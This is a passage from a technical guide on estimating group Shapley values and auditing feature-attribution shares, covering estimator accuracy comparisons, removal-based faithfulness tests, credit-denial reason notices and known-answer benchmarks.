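| Communities | 0.118 | 0.023 | 0.014 | 0.067 |

Across the data sets and budgets where the methods could not evaluate every coalition, Leverage SHAP's error was on average half that of optimized KernelSHAP, ranging from about 5% to 75% of it. Even so, an error of 0.014 on the Communities data means the combined error was about 12% of the combined size of the contributions.

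Much of the accuracy came from pairing. Without pairing, Leverage SHAP was less accurate than optimized KernelSHAP in all four rows. When both methods used pairs and allowed repeats, switching to Leverage SHAP's sampling probabilities reduced the error by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.9 on these data sets. Two programs called KernelSHAP can therefore differ more in accuracy than two methods with different names, so an auditor should test the program that will produce the shares.

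Musco and Witter also added random noise to each v(S), like the noise that comes from estimating it with a small background sample. Leverage SHAP was the most accurate of the three main methods at low and moderate noise. At the highest noise levels, its error was similar to that of optimized KernelSHAP, which was sometimes slightly more accurate. When the coalition values are that noisy, estimating them more accurately is likely to help more than switching methods.

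Fumagalli and colleagues tested OddSHAP against ten other estimators on eight tasks with 14 to 101 players, explaining 30 predictions per task. They allowed about 100 evaluations per player. They computed the exact values by evaluating every coalition for the two neural networks, which classified film reviews and images, and by using TreeSHAP with 50 background rows for the six tree models. The table shows the mean squared error of four estimators divided by OddSHAP's, so a number below 1 means that the estimator had a lower error than OddSHAP. The last column shows the design that sets all interactions among five or more players to zero.

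| Task | Players | Permutation sampling | Leverage SHAP | RegressionMSR | Design without complex interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 14 | 13 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 35 |
| Estate | 15 | 10,000 | 670 | 25 | 3.5 |
| Images | 16 | 9 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 41 |
| Cancer | 30 | 26 | 8 | 71 | 0.15 |
| IL60 (synthetic) | 60 | 81 | 16 | 6 | – |
| CG60 (synthetic) | 60 | 23 | 4 | 12 | – |
| NHANES | 79 | 60 | 11 | 4 | – |
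| Crime | 101 | 21 | 6 | 4 | – |

OddSHAP had the lowest error on the four largest tasks and the second lowest on the other four. Among those four, RegressionMSR did best on both neural networks, the design without complex interactions did best on Cancer, and PolySHAP, a regression that includes interactions among up to three players, did best on Estate. The design that did best on Cancer had about 35 to 41 times OddSHAP's error on the neural networks, so a good result on a tree model is weak evidence that a method will be accurate on a neural network.

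The ranking also depends on the number of evaluations. In experiments by Witter and colleagues, the tree-based version of RegressionMSR was less accurate than KernelSHAP with few evaluations. It generally beat Leverage SHAP with many, once the trees had enough data to fit v well.

In *ShapleyOG*, Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) built on OddSHAP by introducing an estimator that chooses coalitions as it goes. It fits a Gaussian process to the values seen so far, then evaluates the complementary pair of coalitions predicted to most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values. They tested it on 15 tasks with 13 to 111 players, using 30 seeds and budgets of 256 to 8,192 evaluations.

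ShapleyOG had the lowest normalized error at every budget, averaged over the 14 tasks that allowed the full range of budgets. It matched OddSHAP's accuracy with as few as half the evaluations. On the five tasks with 64 or more players, it ranked first in every run, to the precision reported. Results were mixed on tasks with up to 20 players, and its average rank on the 13-player task was between 3.1 and 3.4.

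Comparing methods at an equal number of evaluations ignores the time spent choosing which coalitions to evaluate. Rundel and colleagues found that ShapleyOG's own calculations took about 15 minutes for 8,192 evaluations on the larger tasks. OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner when running the model on one coalition took a hundredth of a second, but ShapleyOG was more accurate for the same total time when each run took a tenth of a second or more.

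R. Teal Witter is an author of the studies that introduced Leverage SHAP, RegressionMSR, OddSHAP and ShapleyOG, and in each study the new method performed best overall. The studies measure error against exact values, which leaves little room for interpretation. But the developers chose the tasks and settings, which is another reason to repeat the test on the model under audit.

### What carries over to groups

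In most of these tasks each player is a single feature, but in the image task the 16 players are square patches of pixels. That task's results are therefore errors in group Shapley values.

Methods for estimating Shapley values work unchanged on groups of features. An estimator uses only a list of players and the value of each coalition it queries, so the calculation is the same whether a player is one column or fifty. The guarantees also hold, with the number of groups in place of the number of features.

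The errors measured for individual features don't carry over to groups, because grouping changes the value function. Interactions inside a group disappear, and interactions across groups involve fewer players. For example, the loan model's three-way interaction between features becomes a two-way interaction between groups, which paired sampling handles exactly. Grouping can therefore make estimation easier, but how much depends on which interacting features share a group.

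The right number of evaluations per player depends on how many players there are. With 60 players, a hundred evaluations per player covers a small fraction of all coalitions. With ten groups, the same rule gives 1,000 evaluations, and evaluating all 1,024 coalitions gives the exact answer with only 24 more.

Summed Shapley values need a separate check. When ten features in a group each have an error of 0.1 points, the error in their sum is 1 point if the errors all have the same sign, about 0.3 points if they are independent, and as little as zero if they cancel. The average size of the features' errors is the same in all three cases, so the analyst should add up the estimates within each run and compare that sum with the exact one.

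Kotsiopoulos and colleagues tested their sampling method directly on group Shapley and Owen values. For the group Shapley value, they simulated a logistic model with four features, two of which were dependent and grouped together. They estimated that group's contribution for 100 cases, using 512 to 16,384 sampling rounds, and repeated the experiment 50 times to get confidence intervals. For the Owen value, they used six features in three groups and estimated the value of one feature.

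In both experiments the error shrank at the predicted rate, at which 32 times as many rounds reduce the typical error by a factor of √32, or about 5.7. In a further Owen experiment, increasing the number of features from 6 to 18 hardly changed the absolute error. The relative error rose slightly because the same bounded output was divided into smaller contributions.

These results support the theory for group and Owen values, but they don't show that the method is the best choice. The experiments used simulated data and didn't compare the method with other estimators. With three groups, evaluating all eight coalitions would also have taken less computation than 512 rounds of sampling.

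### When no exact reference exists

An auditor may have no way to compute exact values for a neural network with 30 groups, but can check an approximation by estimating the same contributions with a second method. Both methods must use the same value function and background rows, but each should draw its own coalitions and calculate the contributions differently. Permutation sampling and the held-out version of RegressionMSR are a good pair because both are unbiased. If their estimates differ by more than random error can explain, there is probably a programming mistake or a mismatch between the value functions.

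Agreement between two methods is weak evidence of their accuracy when the methods are too similar. Witter and colleagues show that RegressionMSR with a linear surrogate and no held-out data gives exactly the same results as Leverage SHAP on the same coalitions, so comparing those two would not help us judge their accuracy.

Confidence intervals measure the random error. For permutation sampling with M independent orders, the standard error of a group's contribution is the standard deviation of its changes divided by √M. If the analyst draws orders in reversed pairs, each pair's average counts as one observation, because the two orders in a pair are not independent. For KernelSHAP and similar regressions, the simplest approach is to repeat the whole calculation with new seeds and measure the spread of the results. Computing the shares in each run gives their spread too.

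An interval can still be far too narrow if the important coalitions are rare. Suppose a model with 20 groups outputs 40 points when all the groups are present and 0 otherwise. Each group's contribution, averaged over all orders, is 2 points, but in any one order the last group is credited with all 40. With 30 random orders, there is a 21% chance that a particular group never comes last, in which case its estimate is 0 with an interval of zero width.

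ShapleyOG reports uncertainty along with its estimates, but the reported uncertainty assumes the Gaussian process describes the value function well. The auditor can check this on smaller cases where the exact contributions are known. About 95% of the 95% intervals should contain the exact contribution.

A convergence curve plots the estimated shares against the evaluation budget to show whether more evaluations would still change them. If the random orders are independent, using four times as many should halve the spread between seeds. When the curve levels off, the random error has become small, but the estimates can still be wrong, as they were with the uncorrected additive surrogate for the loan score.

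The auditor can also fit a set of decision trees to sampled values of v(S), compute the trees' exact Shapley values, and compare them with the approximation's results for the same trees. This tests the approximation on a function with the same number of groups as the real one and roughly the same pattern of contributions. The trees may lack some of the complex interactions of a neural network, in which case the test will probably understate the error.

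## Testing shares by removing groups from the input

A contribution with no estimation error can still give a wrong idea of the model. An auditor can check by removing groups from the input, running the model again and seeing whether the output changes as the contributions imply. Different versions of this test can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so the auditor needs to know which claim each version checks.

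### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two tests for image classifiers. One removes pixels in order of importance, and the other restores them in that order. The deletion test has four steps when applied to groups of features.

1. Rank the groups from the largest contribution to the smallest.
2. Replace the top group's values with baseline values and record the output.
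3. Replace the next group as well, and continue until every group is absent.
4. Plot the output against the fraction of the input removed, and measure the area under the curve.

If the ranking is good, the output falls early, so a smaller area is better. The insertion test starts with every group absent and restores the groups in the same order, so a larger area is better.

Both curves depend only on the ranking. Shares of 50%, 30% and 20% give the same curves as shares of 90%, 6% and 4%, so a good result supports the order of the groups but not the percentages.

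An area is also hard to interpret without a comparison, usually with a random order. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) compared the attribution's order with a random one on 30 sales series. Following the attribution moved the forecast faster, with p < 0.001 for deletion and p < 0.01 for insertion on every random seed. This is good evidence that the ranking carries some information about the model, but even a ranking that gets only the top position right can beat a random order.

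### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Some explanations only name the most important inputs. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two scores for explanations of this kind, which they applied to snippets of text that support a classifier's prediction. If R is the set of named groups, the scores are

- comprehensiveness = output for the full input − output without R
- sufficiency = output for the full input − output with only R

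High comprehensiveness means that the prediction depended on R. Low sufficiency means that R is enough to produce the prediction.

In the loan example, an explanation that names only group A gets 9 on both tests. Removing A lowers the model's score from 12 to 3, so the high score depends on A. But keeping only A also gives a score of 3, so A alone is far from enough to produce the original 12. The 6-point interaction counts in A's favour in the first test and against it in the second.

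If the explanation scores every feature instead of naming a few, the analyst has to choose how many of the top-scoring features to count as named. DeYoung and colleagues average over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of the text to the top 50%.

### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a test that uses the size of the contributions as well as their order. It treats the contributions as a forecast. If the analyst removes a set of groups D, the output should fall by the sum of their contributions. Infidelity is the mean squared error of that forecast:

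infidelity = E[ ( Σ_{g in D} φ(g) − [v(all groups) − v(all groups except D)] )² ]

The average runs over whatever removals the analyst chooses. The original definition also allows other changes to the input, such as adding noise.

The loan score has three possible removals. The table compares the group Shapley values, 6 and 6, with the leave-one-out scores, 9 and 9.

| Groups removed | True drop | Forecast from (6, 6) | Squared error | Forecast from (9, 9) | Squared error |
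|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| A and B | 12 | 12 | 0 | 18 | 36 |
| Mean, single groups only | | | 9 | | 0 |
| Mean, all three removals | | | 6 | | 12 |

If the test removes only one group at a time, the leave-one-out scores have no error and the Shapley values have an error of 9. If the test also removes both groups together and weights all three removals equally, the Shapley values have half the error of the leave-one-out scores. The Shapley values have the lower error whenever removing both groups counts for more than a fifth of the test.

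With all three removals weighted equally, the best possible vector is (7, 7), which misses each drop by 2 points and has an error of 4. It adds up to 14, so it doesn't divide the 12 points. All three vectors give each group a 50% share, so infidelity tests contributions in points, and an auditor who has only the percentages also needs the total to use it.

In general, the contributions that score best depend on which removals the test uses. Yeh and colleagues prove that leave-one-out scores minimize infidelity when the test removes one feature at a time. If the test only removes all the features at once, any contributions with the right total are optimal. Shapley values are optimal when the removals follow the coalition weights of KernelSHAP, which give infinite weight to removing everything and so force the total to be correct. Scoring Shapley values with those removals is circular, because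 Shapley values can be defined as the contributions that score best on that test. The auditor should choose the removals based on how people will use the shares. For example, someone deciding which single data source to drop needs shares that accurately predict the effect of removing one group.

### Groups of unequal size

All these tests began with small units such as pixels or words. Groups can differ greatly in size, and the deletion curve then depends on what the horizontal axis measures. Suppose an additive model has ten features in three groups. Group P has eight features and contributes 6 points, Q has one feature and contributes 4, and R has one feature and contributes 2.

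| Order of removal | Output at each stage | Area with equal steps per group | Area with steps in proportion to size |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | 12, 6, 2, 0 | 4.67 | 7.7 |
| Q, R, P | 12, 8, 6, 0 | 6.67 | 4.1 |

Ranking groups correctly by contribution scores best when each group removed counts as one step. If the axis instead measures the fraction of features removed, ranking by contribution per feature scores better. Counting each group as one step is the right choice for testing group shares, because the shares refer to whole groups.

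Steps can also be too coarse. In very large images, the evidence may occupy less than 0.01% of the pixels, so if the steps are evenly spaced, the first can remove all of it. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) uses logarithmically spaced steps for this reason.

The same problem affects comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Testing an explanation that names P involves removing 80% of the features, which would lower the output under almost any model. The usual remedy is to compare the group with a control of the same size. *AtomEx* (2026), which explains image classifiers with groups of pixels, compares each group with a control of the same shape in a shifted position. It also tests groups with negative contributions, but could only partly confirm their signs. For data in a table, the control can be a random set with the same number of features. In this example, removing eight random features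 would lower the output by 9.6 points on average, compared with 6 for P, so P's features matter less than average even though P is the largest contributor.

When all groups are about the same size, random groups are a sufficient control. *Interventional Analysis of Evidence Faithfulness in Generative Cloud Removal* (2026) replaces the top-ranked 10% to 40% of groups with content from another satellite scene, does the same with randomly chosen groups, and reports a confidence interval for the difference.

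For infidelity, the main precaution is to remove whole groups. If the test drops each feature independently with probability ½, all eight features of P disappear together in only one draw in 256, so the test barely measures P's contribution as a group. With five groups there are only 31 possible removals, so the auditor can run them all and report the true drops next to the forecasts. This avoids sampling and lets readers apply their own weights.

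### Why the tests disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their proof is a single example with four features, each 0 or 1. The model's score is 20 when all four equal 1, and removing a single feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Infidelity uses these single removals, while the other two tests use only the two features with the largest contributions.

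| Contributions of features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different method does best on each test. The model isn't especially unusual, since adding a feature never lowers its score, though its features interact strongly. Removing feature 3 alone lowers the score by 2 and removing feature 4 alone lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19.

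Shanklin and colleagues then show that eight published tests are all combinations of three choices.

- Comparisons: which altered inputs the test runs through the model.
- Assessment: what counts as a favourable result for each altered input.
- Aggregation: how the test combines the results into one number.

Comprehensiveness, for example, makes one comparison, and a larger drop is better. Infidelity averages the forecasting error over many comparisons, and a smaller error is better. Another of the eight, faithfulness correlation, removes random sets of features and correlates their summed contributions with the drops. It would give (6, 6) and (9, 9) the same result, because multiplying every contribution by the same positive number leaves a correlation unchanged.

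The tests would disagree even if every calculation were exact, so Shanklin and colleagues reject the view that they are noisy measurements of the same quantity. In their view, an explanation is "faithful" if its claim about the model is correct, but a list of contributions can be read as several different claims. It could be a forecast of what happens when someone removes a group, a ranking, or a way of picking out the groups that matter most. The infidelity example supports this view, because the vector (9, 9) is right as a forecast for single groups but wrong as a division of 12 points.

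### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues apply their framework to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. A notice has to state the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rules requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". The interpretation doesn't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons.

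Their case is a procedure by Vijayan Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied to patent it. The procedure groups related features into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history. It then computes group Shapley values for the model's log odds of default, using an approved applicant as the single baseline. The factors with the largest contributions are given as the reasons.

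Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores best on a version of faithfulness correlation that weights removals as KernelSHAP does. They then consider whether the purpose of the notices justifies the baseline and weighting used in the procedure's comparisons.

Lenders use notices to explain why they refused an application instead of approving it, so the baseline should be someone the lender would approve. One method suggested in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Notices should also help applicants see where they fell short, which favours a baseline close to the threshold over an ideal customer. The bank's procedure allows a baseline close to the threshold, but its published illustration uses a more favourable one, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

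The weighting is harder to justify because it determines how the Shapley value treats interactions. In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilization (using much of the available credit) raise the log odds by 4 only when they occur together. The other two factors act independently.

| Factor | Shapley contribution | Drop if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
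| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. But correcting the utilization figure alone would help the applicant more than correcting either of the other two. If that figure were wrong in the file, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

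Ranking factors by their individual drops doesn't always solve the problem. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, improving only one leaves the penalty in place. Each factor then has a drop of zero, although together they cause the whole penalty.

The standard tests don't show which notice is better either, because they disagree. On the log-odds scale, the notice naming missed payments and inquiries has a comprehensiveness of 5.5, which is worse than the 7 for the notice naming missed payments and utilization. But the first notice has the better sufficiency score, 4 compared with 6.5. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting supports a baseline near the approval threshold but leaves the treatment of interactions open, and they leave the assessment and aggregation choices for future work. A lender could reduce the risk by checking whether any factor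 missing from the notice has a larger individual drop than the ones in it.

### Unrealistic inputs

Removing a group may change the output because the model has lost information, but also because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. Every test so far assumes the first cause. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that if an oval patch of an image is restored onto a plain background, a classifier may recognize it as a balloon. They therefore start the insertion test from a blurred image. For the deletion test they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

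*Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that this trade-off is hard to avoid. Replacement values that remove more information also move images away from the training data faster, and filling the gaps with a generative model didn't resolve the problem.

Lin and colleagues give a bound that shows how much unrealistic inputs can matter. Suppose two models have outputs between −B and B and differ by at most ε on realistic inputs. If a fraction Q of the filled-in inputs is realistic, the models' average outputs after removal can differ by up to

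ε·Q + 2B·(1 − Q)

With B = 1, ε = 0.01 and Q = 0.9, this is 0.209. Two models that are almost identical in use could therefore get very different results in a removal test, even if only a tenth of the altered inputs are unrealistic.

Insertion has the problem from the start, because its first input has no real content. *Back to the Baseline* found that the insertion score favours attributions that make the input realistic again in the fewest steps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) recommends deletion because the first deletion steps stay close to the real input. It also notes that insertion rewards attributions that spread importance widely. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) likewise found that insertion tended to favour broader maps and ranked methods differently from deletion, so it doesn't rank methods by insertion alone.

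A model can also reach the same output in a different way. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that high confidence on a partly restored image doesn't show that the network used the same internal computation as on the original.

For data in a table, the analyst can avoid unrealistic combinations by drawing the removed values from their conditional distribution, but this changes what the test measures. In the earlier example where the model uses only x1, removing x1 lowers the output from 2 to 0 with marginal values but only to 1.6 with conditional ones, because x1 can be largely predicted from the correlated x2. A conditional test would therefore understate how much the model relies on x1. The conditional contributions of 1.2 and 0.8 would fail a marginal test, although they are correct for their own value function. The test should use the same value function as the shares, unless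 it is meant to check whether that function was the right one to report.

### Removal followed by retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues took a different approach to unrealistic inputs in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their method, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), makes these inputs normal for the model by retraining it on them.

1. Compute an attribution for every case in the training and test data.
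2. In each case, replace the features with the highest scores, say the top 30%, with a fixed value such as the mean.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training data and measure its accuracy on the altered test data.
4. Repeat with other percentages and with a random ranking.

If the attribution found the informative features, accuracy should fall further than it does with the random ranking. Sarpong and Commey describe a counterpart, KAR ("keep and retrain"), which keeps only the top features and should leave accuracy high. When features are grouped, the method replaces whole groups, and the random ranking should remove the same number of features each time.

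Hooker and colleagues showed the need for retraining in an experiment on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The original classifier was 76.68% accurate. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a new model trained on images with the same proportion of pixels replaced reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar inputs rather than the loss of information.

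They then tested several popular attribution methods on three image collections, training five models for each setting. The basic methods were no better than a random ranking at finding the informative pixels. Two methods that combine many noisy attributions did much better, one by averaging their squares and the other by taking their variance.

Retraining tests a different model, as refitting without a group does, so accuracy may not fall until every group that carries the same information is gone. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest looking for a sudden fall in accuracy as the percentage removed increases. If the same group ranks first in every case, ROAR measures only the loss from refitting without that group.

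Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, only four of them related to the outcome, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 unrelated features first. As features were removed in that order, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12 were gone. They conclude that the test without retraining made a bad ranking look good.

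But all 16 features also shared a large noise term. A least-squares model gives weight to the 12 unrelated features because they help it subtract that noise from the other four. The original model did rely on them, so its loss of accuracy at least partly reflected that reliance. Retraining showed only that a new model did not need them.

### Leaks and proposed repairs

Retraining also creates a problem, because the pattern of missing values can reveal the outcome. Suppose an attribution ranks income first for every borrower who defaulted and past repayment first for everyone else. After step 2, a blank income field identifies the defaulters. A new model can then predict perfectly from the blanks, so the attribution will wrongly appear to have missed the important features.

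*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) showed that this happens in practice. When a fixed value replaced the missing pixels, the pattern of missing pixels alone carried almost as much information about the class as the altered images did. The paper's alternative, ROAD, doesn't retrain the model, and it fills in the missing pixels so that their pattern is harder to detect.

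Researchers have since proposed several other repairs.

- *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) trains and tests on the same kind of masked images. The choice of what to mask doesn't depend on the image, its label or the attribution, so the pattern can't reveal the class. But the test deletes one patch at a time, so it can't check how patches interact.
- *F-Fidelity* (2024) is a test designed to withstand unrealistic inputs. In trials on images, time series and text, it was better than earlier tests at ranking explanations that the researchers had deliberately made worse by known amounts.
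- *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) regenerates the input without the removed content, so the original model can stay as it is. It uses random deletions of the same number of items as a control.

None of these has become a neutral standard. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry attributions. Developers can also optimize an attribution for the test itself, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does for insertion and deletion curves. It reports results for two kinds of replacement because the choice affects the scores. A high score is weaker evidence when the method was built to achieve it, so an auditor should include at least one test that was not used to develop the method.

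For an audit of a model in use, it is usually most informative to remove whole groups without retraining the model, and to repeat the test with two or three plausible sets of replacement values. If the results agree, they are less likely to be caused by unrealistic inputs. Retraining without a group can then show whether the remaining features can replace it.

### Models that learn their own groups

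Removal tests check for a mismatch between a model and a separate explanation of it. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with the contributions built in, which is meant to prevent this mismatch. The model's prediction is a weighted sum of outputs, each computed from one group of features, so the contributions always add up to the prediction.

They argue that such a model needs groups because contributions from single features can't represent interactions. Their measure is the insertion error, which for a set of features S is the absolute difference between the change in the true function when S is added to an empty input and the sum of the contributions inside S.

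The loan score illustrates this, with A and B as the units. Adding A alone raises the score by 3, adding B alone raises it by 3, and adding both raises it by 12. No two contributions can match all three changes. Contributions of 3 and 3 are 6 too low for the change from adding both, while the Shapley values of 6 and 6 are each 3 too high for the change from adding one unit alone. The total error is 6 in both cases, which is the size of the interaction and the smallest total possible. But if the explanation can include a third group containing all the features, contributions of 3 for A, 3 for B and 6 for the third group match all three changes exactly.

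You et al. prove this in general. For a polynomial with m terms, m groups are enough to reduce the insertion error to zero, and m groups are also enough for the deletion error. For single features, they prove a lower bound on the error for certain polynomials and calculate that the bound grows exponentially with the number of features.

The average error can be small despite this growth, because the bound concerns the total error over all sets of features, whose number also grows exponentially. In the insertion example with d features, giving every feature a contribution of zero produces a total error of 2·2^(d/3). Averaged over 2^d sets, this error shrinks as d increases. The bound also doesn't limit the accuracy of predictions on complete inputs. The weights can depend on the whole input, so contributions from single features can still add up to the right prediction. The argument does show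 that one number per feature can't describe how a model with interactions behaves on every partial input.

The same limit applies to the groups in most audits, because they don't overlap and the zero-error result requires overlapping groups whenever terms share features. An auditor could use overlapping groups by reporting the loan score as 25% from income alone, 25% from repayment alone and 50% from the two in combination. This is less simple than reporting 50% each, but it correctly predicts the effect of every removal.

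Sum-of-Parts turns an existing network into a model of this kind in three steps.

1. A trained component scores the features and forms up to 20 groups, each containing 20% of the features. The groups can overlap and differ from case to case.
2. The original network, which stays fixed, makes a prediction from each group with everything else masked.
3. A second trained component gives each group a weight, often zero, and the model adds up the weighted predictions.

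You and colleagues tested it on photographs, text and simulated maps of matter in the universe. The comparison methods included other models with built-in contributions, as well as standard attributions, which they converted into models by keeping only the top 20% of features.

| Model | Photographs (error rate) | Cosmology maps (squared error) | Text (error rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 9.7% | 0.009 | 31.8% |
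| Sum-of-Parts | 26.7% | 0.025 | 36.6% |
| SHAP, top 20% of features | 30.6% | 0.028 | 45.5% |

Sum-of-Parts had the lowest error among the explainable models on photographs and maps, and tied for the lowest on text. Some of that advantage may come from using more of the input, since it could combine 20 groups and the converted attributions had only one. Using two groups instead of five raised its error on photographs by 6 percentage points, but using more than five made little difference.

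However, it made almost three times as many errors on photographs as the original network. The network in step 2 has to work with 80% of the image masked, so the model itself now has to process unrealistic inputs.

On photographs, Sum-of-Parts also had the best insertion and deletion scores, at 0.930 and 0.109. Some other methods did better on deletion in the other tasks. You et al. attribute this to a bias in the test toward models that use only a few features, whose predictions weaken quickly when those features are removed, whether or not the explanation is faithful. They also checked whether the shapes of the groups leaked the photograph's class by training a classifier to guess the class from the shapes alone. It was right 0.1% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 13.4% for one of the converted attributions.

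These results show that learned groups can describe a model's predictions with less loss of accuracy than earlier designs. The groups don't explain the original network, because Sum-of-Parts is a new model with different predictions. Each group's contribution to the final sum is exact, but the method doesn't explain how the fixed network processes the features within a group.

When the model predicted the density of matter in the cosmology task, large empty regions called voids had an average weight of 50.7% and dense clusters had 34.0%. A group's contribution is its weight times its own prediction, so these weights equal contribution shares only if all the groups predict the same value.

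## Testing shares against known answers and retrained models

The results of removal tests depend on how the analyst alters the input. An auditor can also run the attribution method on a problem with a known answer, or retrain the model and see whether the shares change.

### Two kinds of known answer

To build a test with a known answer, an analyst can write the model's formula by hand and work out the correct contributions from it. The analyst can instead write the process that generates the data, train a model on those data, and check whether the attribution picks out the features that determine the outcome. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, draw the same distinction and point out that a model may rely on features that don't determine the outcome.

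An attribution can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose the outcome y equals a signal s. Feature x1 is s + d, where d is unrelated noise, and feature x2 is d alone. All of these variables average zero. The model x1 − x2 then predicts y perfectly. When s = 1 and d = 2, x1 is 3 and x2 is 2, and their marginal contributions are 3 and −2.

These contributions are correct for the formula, because each is a coefficient times a distance from the average. But x2 has no association with the outcome, so its correct share is zero in a test based on the data. x2 is a suppressor variable, and it gets credit because the model uses it to remove the noise from x1.

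Scoring each feature by its covariance with the model's output has the opposite problem. The covariance of x2 with x1 − x2 is zero, although raising x2 by one unit lowers the prediction by one. If x1 and x2 form one group, their contribution is 3 − 2 = 1, which equals the signal and passes both tests.

### A linear benchmark

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) built an early benchmark from this idea in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. They used 8 × 8-pixel images from two classes. The signal that separated the classes appeared in the upper left and lower left. A distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right, and correlated noise covered the whole image. For each of five signal strengths, they generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images and trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each data set.

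Each method's score was the probability that a random signal pixel received more importance than a random non-signal pixel, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Permutation importance and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one case, levelled off at about 0.6. Permutation importance gave the upper right, which held no class information, more importance than the lower left, which held the signal without the distractor. SHAP did moderately well with a setting that accounts for correlated features. The best methods, including one that uses each pixel's covariance with the output, came close to 1 when the signal was strongest.

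Those methods may have described the classifiers correctly despite their low scores, because the classifiers could use the upper right to cancel the distractor. Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is associated with the outcome, because they think people usually read explanations that way. Their benchmark therefore tests whether an attribution supports claims about the data.

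*AGOP-IxG* (2026) has a more recent benchmark whose correct answers are shares. In its linear version, 5 of 20 features determine the class and the other 15 are noise. The correct share of a relevant feature is the absolute value of its weight times its distance from the average, divided by the sum of these amounts. But the attributions explain a trained network, which classified about 92% of test cases correctly. The benchmark scores only those cases, but a wrong share could still come from either the network or the attribution method.

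### Models with known formulas

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) remove that ambiguity by setting the weights of small neural networks by hand. Each network has one behaviour to test, such as an interaction or two features that cancel. They derive the correct answers by replacing inputs with a baseline value, usually 0. The table shows the mean squared error of four methods. Integrated gradients adds up the model's slope along a straight path from the baseline to the case.

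| Behaviour | Shapley sampling | KernelSHAP | LIME | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Features that cancel | 0.055 | 0.470 | 0.179 | 0.175 |
| Interaction with a category | 0.073 | 0.128 | 0.099 | 0.000 |
| All conditions must hold | 0.010 | 0.355 | 0.064 | 0.000 |

Every method in the table passed the simplest test, so a benchmark made only of weighted sums would not distinguish between them. Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP estimate the same values when they use the same baseline, so most of the gap between them is probably estimation error.

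The remaining error of Shapley sampling may partly reflect a difference in definition. In the loan example, replacing one input at a time gave 9 and 9, while averaging over orders gave 6 and 6, because the two methods divide an interaction differently. An exact Shapley value can therefore count as an error on a benchmark that defines the answer another way.

A known formula is a less reliable source of correct answers when the network is trained rather than handcrafted. In the interaction test, the error of integrated gradients rose from 0 to 0.084 when a trained network replaced the handcrafted one. The trained network only approximated the formula, so the formula's answer was no longer exactly right for it.

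The benchmark also exposed a bug in a popular software library's version of DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. DeepLIFT should have given no credit to features that had no effect on the predicted class, but this version had an error of 62.9. The library applied a normalization step to the wrong output. With the correct output and normalization, the error fell to zero. An auditor can check a program in the same way by running it on the loan formula, for which it should give each of the two groups a share of 6.

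One of the image tests comes close to testing group shares, because it measures how methods divide credit between a shape and its background. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, three methods placed 94% to 96% of a convolutional network's attribution on the shape. When certain shapes usually appeared on certain backgrounds, that share fell to between 50% and 53%. Lee, Wong and colleagues explain that the network had learned to use the background. A test that counted only credit on the shape as correct would have penalized the attributions for reflecting this.

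### Benchmarks that score groups

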